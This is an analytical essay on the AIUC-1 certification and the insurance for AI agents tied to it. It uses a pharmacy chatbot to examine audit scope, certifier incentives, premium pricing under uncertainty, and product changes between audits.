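The July 2026 release of AIUC-1 has 51 requirements, on subjects from customer data to catastrophic misuse. The company supplied them with AIUC's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, its response to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. Some requirements concern paperwork, such as a plan for who does what after a harmful answer. Others concern the software, such as limits on which tools an agent can use. Six call for outside tests at least every three months:

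- resistance to jailbreaks and other attacks
- harmful answers
- answers outside the agent's job
- other risks specific to the agent or customer
- made-up facts
- unauthorised use of tools

An auditor accredited by AIUC reviews the supplier's controls, while AIUC runs the technical tests, reviews the auditor's material and issues the certificate. Sensiba, a provisionally accredited auditor, says that auditors examine production code, configuration and logs, and that each agent is tested with thousands of adversarial prompts before certification. The audit is annual. Sigman (2026), writing for the accredited auditor Schellman in *What is AIUC-1?*, estimates that the assessment takes four to eight weeks.

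The certificate indicates that a particular agent met the requirements that applied to it. The voice-agent company ElevenLabs says it holds one, and the software company Intercom says the same of its customer-service agent, Fin. The published requirements set no maximum failure rate, so a buyer cannot tell from the certificate alone whether an agent gives a harmful answer once in a hundred conversations or once in a million. AIUC warns against treating certification as a guarantee of safety, or as proof that an agent is properly set up for a particular customer.

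The pharmacy chain would need to check the scope of the tests especially carefully. AIUC-1 gives healthcare advice as an example of an answer outside an agent's job, but the pharmacy's chatbot is meant to give advice about medicines. A test that rewarded the chatbot for declining such questions would measure the wrong thing. The supplier would need to list wrong doses and missed drug interactions among the agent's specific risks, and the chain should ask to see that list.

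### Who decides what to check

Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, argues in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that suppliers have a lot of control over the audit because they choose the auditor and decide which agent, tools and data the audit covers. A supplier could get certification for a chatbot that only answers questions and then sell a version that also orders repeat prescriptions.

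AIUC's position is more unusual because it writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. By contrast, independent accredited bodies certify companies against ISO 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. Zeltser, too, makes the comparison with credit ratings before 2008.

AIUC discloses its commercial interest, and some of its advice runs against that interest. It told the Financial Stability Board that banks should be free to use other frameworks, and that relying on a few assurance providers could create "correlated false confidence". This candour makes its account of the standard more believable, but buyers still have no independent way to check how strictly AIUC grades its tests.

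Zeltser considers the audit report useful evidence that someone tested controls specific to agents. He advises buyers to find out which model versions, tools and data flows it covers, and to ask for the latest quarterly results. He also recommends looking closely at the evidence for the safety and misuse requirements, because documents alone can satisfy some of them. For example, a supplier can meet the requirement on chemical and biological weapons by documenting its guardrails.

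### Why an insurer's judgment might carry weight

The Institute for Law and AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues for compulsory liability insurance instead of certifiers chosen by developers, because an insurer that wrongly approves a dangerous chatbot may have to pay claims from its own capital, while a certifier still keeps its fee.

AIUC claims to apply this principle by linking insurance to its audits. According to Insurance Journal (2025), the company offers cover to suppliers and their customers, with better terms for safer systems. ElevenLabs says that a policy backed by AIUC-1 covers its voice agents, and that it was the first company to use such a policy.

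But AIUC does not appear to pay most of the claims. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* reports that the insurer Beazley backs the policies. AIUC earns a commission on them and a further commission that depends on results, according to *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), a guide from Mindgard, which sells AI security testing. AIUC would therefore lose some income if certified agents caused many claims, but Beazley would bear most of the cost. AIUC also earns nothing on a policy it does not sell, so it has a reason to certify agents. The pharmacy chain would learn more by finding out whether Beazley had examined the test results itself.

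### How uncertainty changes a premium

The following invented example shows how an insurer could use evidence about a safeguard to set a price. An insurer covers 100 pharmacies that use the same chatbot and filter. Without the filter, it would expect claims of $200,000 a year at each pharmacy. To allow for uncertainty about the filter, it charges the expected cost plus half the difference between that cost and the cost if the filter turns out to be weak. The example leaves out expenses, profit and ordinary variation in claims.

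| Evidence about the filter | Estimated reduction in claims | Expected claims per pharmacy | Addition for uncertainty | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No credible test | None | $200,000 | $0 | $200,000 |
| Small test | 20% or 80%, equally likely | $100,000 | $30,000 | $130,000 |
| Large, well-run test | 50% | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 |

After the small test, the insurer expects the same average reduction as after the large one, but charges each pharmacy $30,000 more because that estimate might be wrong. Insuring more pharmacies would not remove this risk, because a weak filter would be weak at all of them, and total claims would come to $16 million instead of the expected $10 million. A better test could save the 100 pharmacies up to $3 million a year, far more than most chatbot evaluations cost.

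Another difficulty for a real insurer is that the supplier's test measures harmful answers rather than claims. A filter that halves harmful answers might leave claims almost unchanged if it misses the few mistakes that put people in hospital.

### Why the signal may be weak

Insurers usually set prices from long records of past losses, which barely exist for AI agents. An insurer that has covered 30 independent agents for a year without a claim can rule out only a claim rate above about 10% a year, by the same rule as for a test with no failures. It would have learned even less if several of the agents used the same model. The market is small enough for Insurance Thought Leadership to name every early provider. One of them, Armilla (2025), sells a policy that explicitly covers AI failures and has evaluated more than 500 systems to help it decide what to insure. Such evaluations can partly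 make up for the lack of past claims, but the insurer's judgment then depends on the quality of the tests.

Payout limits also make premiums a less accurate measure of risk. Suppose a chatbot has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $10 million of harm. The expected cost is $10,000 a year, but an insurer whose policy pays at most $1 million needs to charge only $1,000 for that risk. A low premium may therefore mean that someone other than the insurer would bear most of the worst losses. Why You Should Join, a newsletter that promotes start-ups to job seekers, reports that AIUC's highest limit is $50 million, which would cover most mistakes by a pharmacy chatbot but not a catastrophe.

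Exclusions can remove a risk from a policy. AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American have asked American regulators to let them limit their liability for AI, according to a Financial Times report cited by S&P Global. The law firm Ropes & Gray says several insurers have no current plans to use the exclusions they have filed, though they could introduce them when a policy comes up for renewal. Some insurers already cap payouts for AI below the policy's overall limit. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* warns that insurers are narrowing their cyber, professional and employment policies separately, so a company with all three may still have no cover for a particular AI failure.

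An insurer's general exclusion for AI is poor evidence about any one product, since it applies to careful and careless suppliers alike. A policy that specifically covers wrong medical advice would be better evidence, especially if the insurer had offered worse terms for a similar chatbot without the filter. The pharmacy chain should ask for the exclusions and limits, and check whether the policy covers the chain or only the supplier.

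Munich Re's aiSure insurance is closer to a safety claim, because it pays if a model's accuracy falls below an agreed threshold. A buyer can compare that threshold with the supplier's test results, and a supplier who is confident in those results should be willing to accept a strict threshold.

### When a certificate stops describing the product

An AI agent can change many times during the year between audits. If the supplier replaces the model on a random day and AIUC tests every three months, customers spend about six and a half weeks on average using a version that no outsider has tested. AIUC-1 requires the supplier to test important changes internally before release, but none of its published requirements makes the certificate lapse when the product changes.

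The standard leaves the supplier to define which changes need formal approval, and gives a 10% change in evaluation results as an example. A serious decline in safety could stay under that threshold. If the share of harmless answers falls from 95% to 91%, the score drops by only about 4%, but the share of harmful answers nearly doubles, from 5% to 9%. A threshold for a safety test should therefore apply to the failure rate.

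In its response to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC proposes a longer list of changes that should trigger a new assessment, including changes to models, filters, tools, permissions and users. It recommends repeating only the affected checks where the rest of the system has clearly stayed the same. For the pharmacy's chatbot, this might mean:

| Change | Results that may no longer hold | What to check |
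|---|---|---|
| The chatbot can now order repeat prescriptions | Tests of tool use and data access | Unauthorised orders, spending limits and human approval |
| The supplier loosens the filter to reduce refusals | Tests of harmful answers and attacks | Dangerous answers and over-refusal |
| The supplier changes the underlying model | Almost all tests of behaviour | The full set of technical tests |
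| The chain opens the service to teenagers | Tests with adult users | Questions and risks specific to teenagers |

Targeted checks are much more practical than a full audit after every change. If a supplier adopted a new model every two months and each audit took four to eight weeks, it would spend between half and nearly all of its time under audit. But a change may affect more than the targeted check covers. For example, a new ordering tool brings outside text into the chatbot's conversations, which may make the chatbot easier to attack.

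Brundage and colleagues, two of whom work for AIUC, recommend combining three kinds of check. Auditors would periodically examine things that change slowly, such as how a company makes safety decisions. A new release or a serious incident would trigger a separate review. Between these reviews, automated monitoring would check for changes in settings or behaviour.

The pharmacy chain could do some of this monitoring itself by sending the chatbot the same few hundred questions every week and having pharmacists check any answer that changes substantially. Its contract with the supplier could require advance notice of changes and treat the certificate as suspended until the relevant tests are complete. AIUC recommends keeping records of what an agent did, including its tool calls and human approvals, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached a decision. Those records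 would also help settle an insurance claim.

### What buyers say they want

The most detailed accounts of buyers' views come from interviews by Fathom, an organisation that argues for shared standards and independent verification. *The Missing Layer* draws on Fathom's interviews with people in healthcare, finance and property. Dave Garland, whose firm invests on behalf of the National Association of Realtors, said he asks who validated a product and who had financial leverage over the validator. He also asks suppliers whether they will accept liability: "are you willing to underwrite the risk?"

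Girish Nadkarni, chief AI officer at the Mount Sinai hospital group, said hiring external auditors for every use of AI would be unworkable, but for high-risk decisions it becomes almost standard. His hospitals monitor clinical tools with AI judges, human sign-off and measured error rates. Steve Abbott of the payroll company Gusto also wanted more oversight for riskier uses. Fathom's *Congressional Briefing*, from May 2026, reports similar concerns from four organisations. These few people work at organisations that take the problem seriously, and the group that chose them has its own position on the solution, so their views may not be typical.

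Shea Brown, who runs the assurance firm BABL AI, says in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that clients cannot tell which evaluators are competent. According to Fathom, large companies tend to call one of a few well-known evaluators. Brown sells assurance and would benefit from accreditation, but his account suggests that an evaluator's reputation can matter more to buyers than the quality of its methods.

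Many organisations also lack their own evidence to compare with a supplier's claims. About 70% of the operators questioned for a Fortune article (2026) did not measure what AI did for their business. The question concerned productivity, so some may still track safety, but a company that doesn't measure AI's benefits is unlikely to measure its harms well.

### What changes their decisions

Buyers' stated concerns about assurance do not fit easily with their spending. Garland called the absence of assurance the biggest barrier to AI adoption in traditional industries, yet Fathom estimates that business spending on generative AI more than tripled in 2025, to $37 billion. ElevenLabs also had many large customers before it could offer them insurance. Better assurance might have persuaded other companies to buy, or these companies to choose safer products, but the spending figures don't show whether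 it would have done so.

Procurement rules could have a more direct effect, because a supplier that fails to meet them loses the sale. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* tells auditors to confirm that a customer's procurement policy includes audit requirements for suppliers. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits when they buy AI, with stricter rules in health and defence, and to make developers of the most capable models carry explicit insurance for AI risks. The first is guidance and the second is a proposal, so neither is evidence of what buyers currently enforce.

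Insurance requirements can have a powerful effect, as they have in shipping. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes how tankers carrying Iranian oil could not unload after losing access to insurance, because nearly all major oil ports require it. Iran's oil exports then fell sharply. The effect came from a rule that ports enforced, and a voluntary certificate for a chatbot gives buyers no comparable reason to reject an uncertified one.

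None of these interviews, guidelines or proposals measures whether a certificate or an insurance policy changes which product a buyer chooses. AIUC-1's promoters say it speeds up sales, but even if it does, buyers might be responding to the certificate and ignoring the test results behind it. To test this, researchers could give procurement staff descriptions of similar chatbots, randomly varying whether each has a certificate and whether its test results are strong or weak. If staff preferred a certified chatbot with weak results to an uncertified one with strong results, the certificate would be leading them to choose the less safe product.
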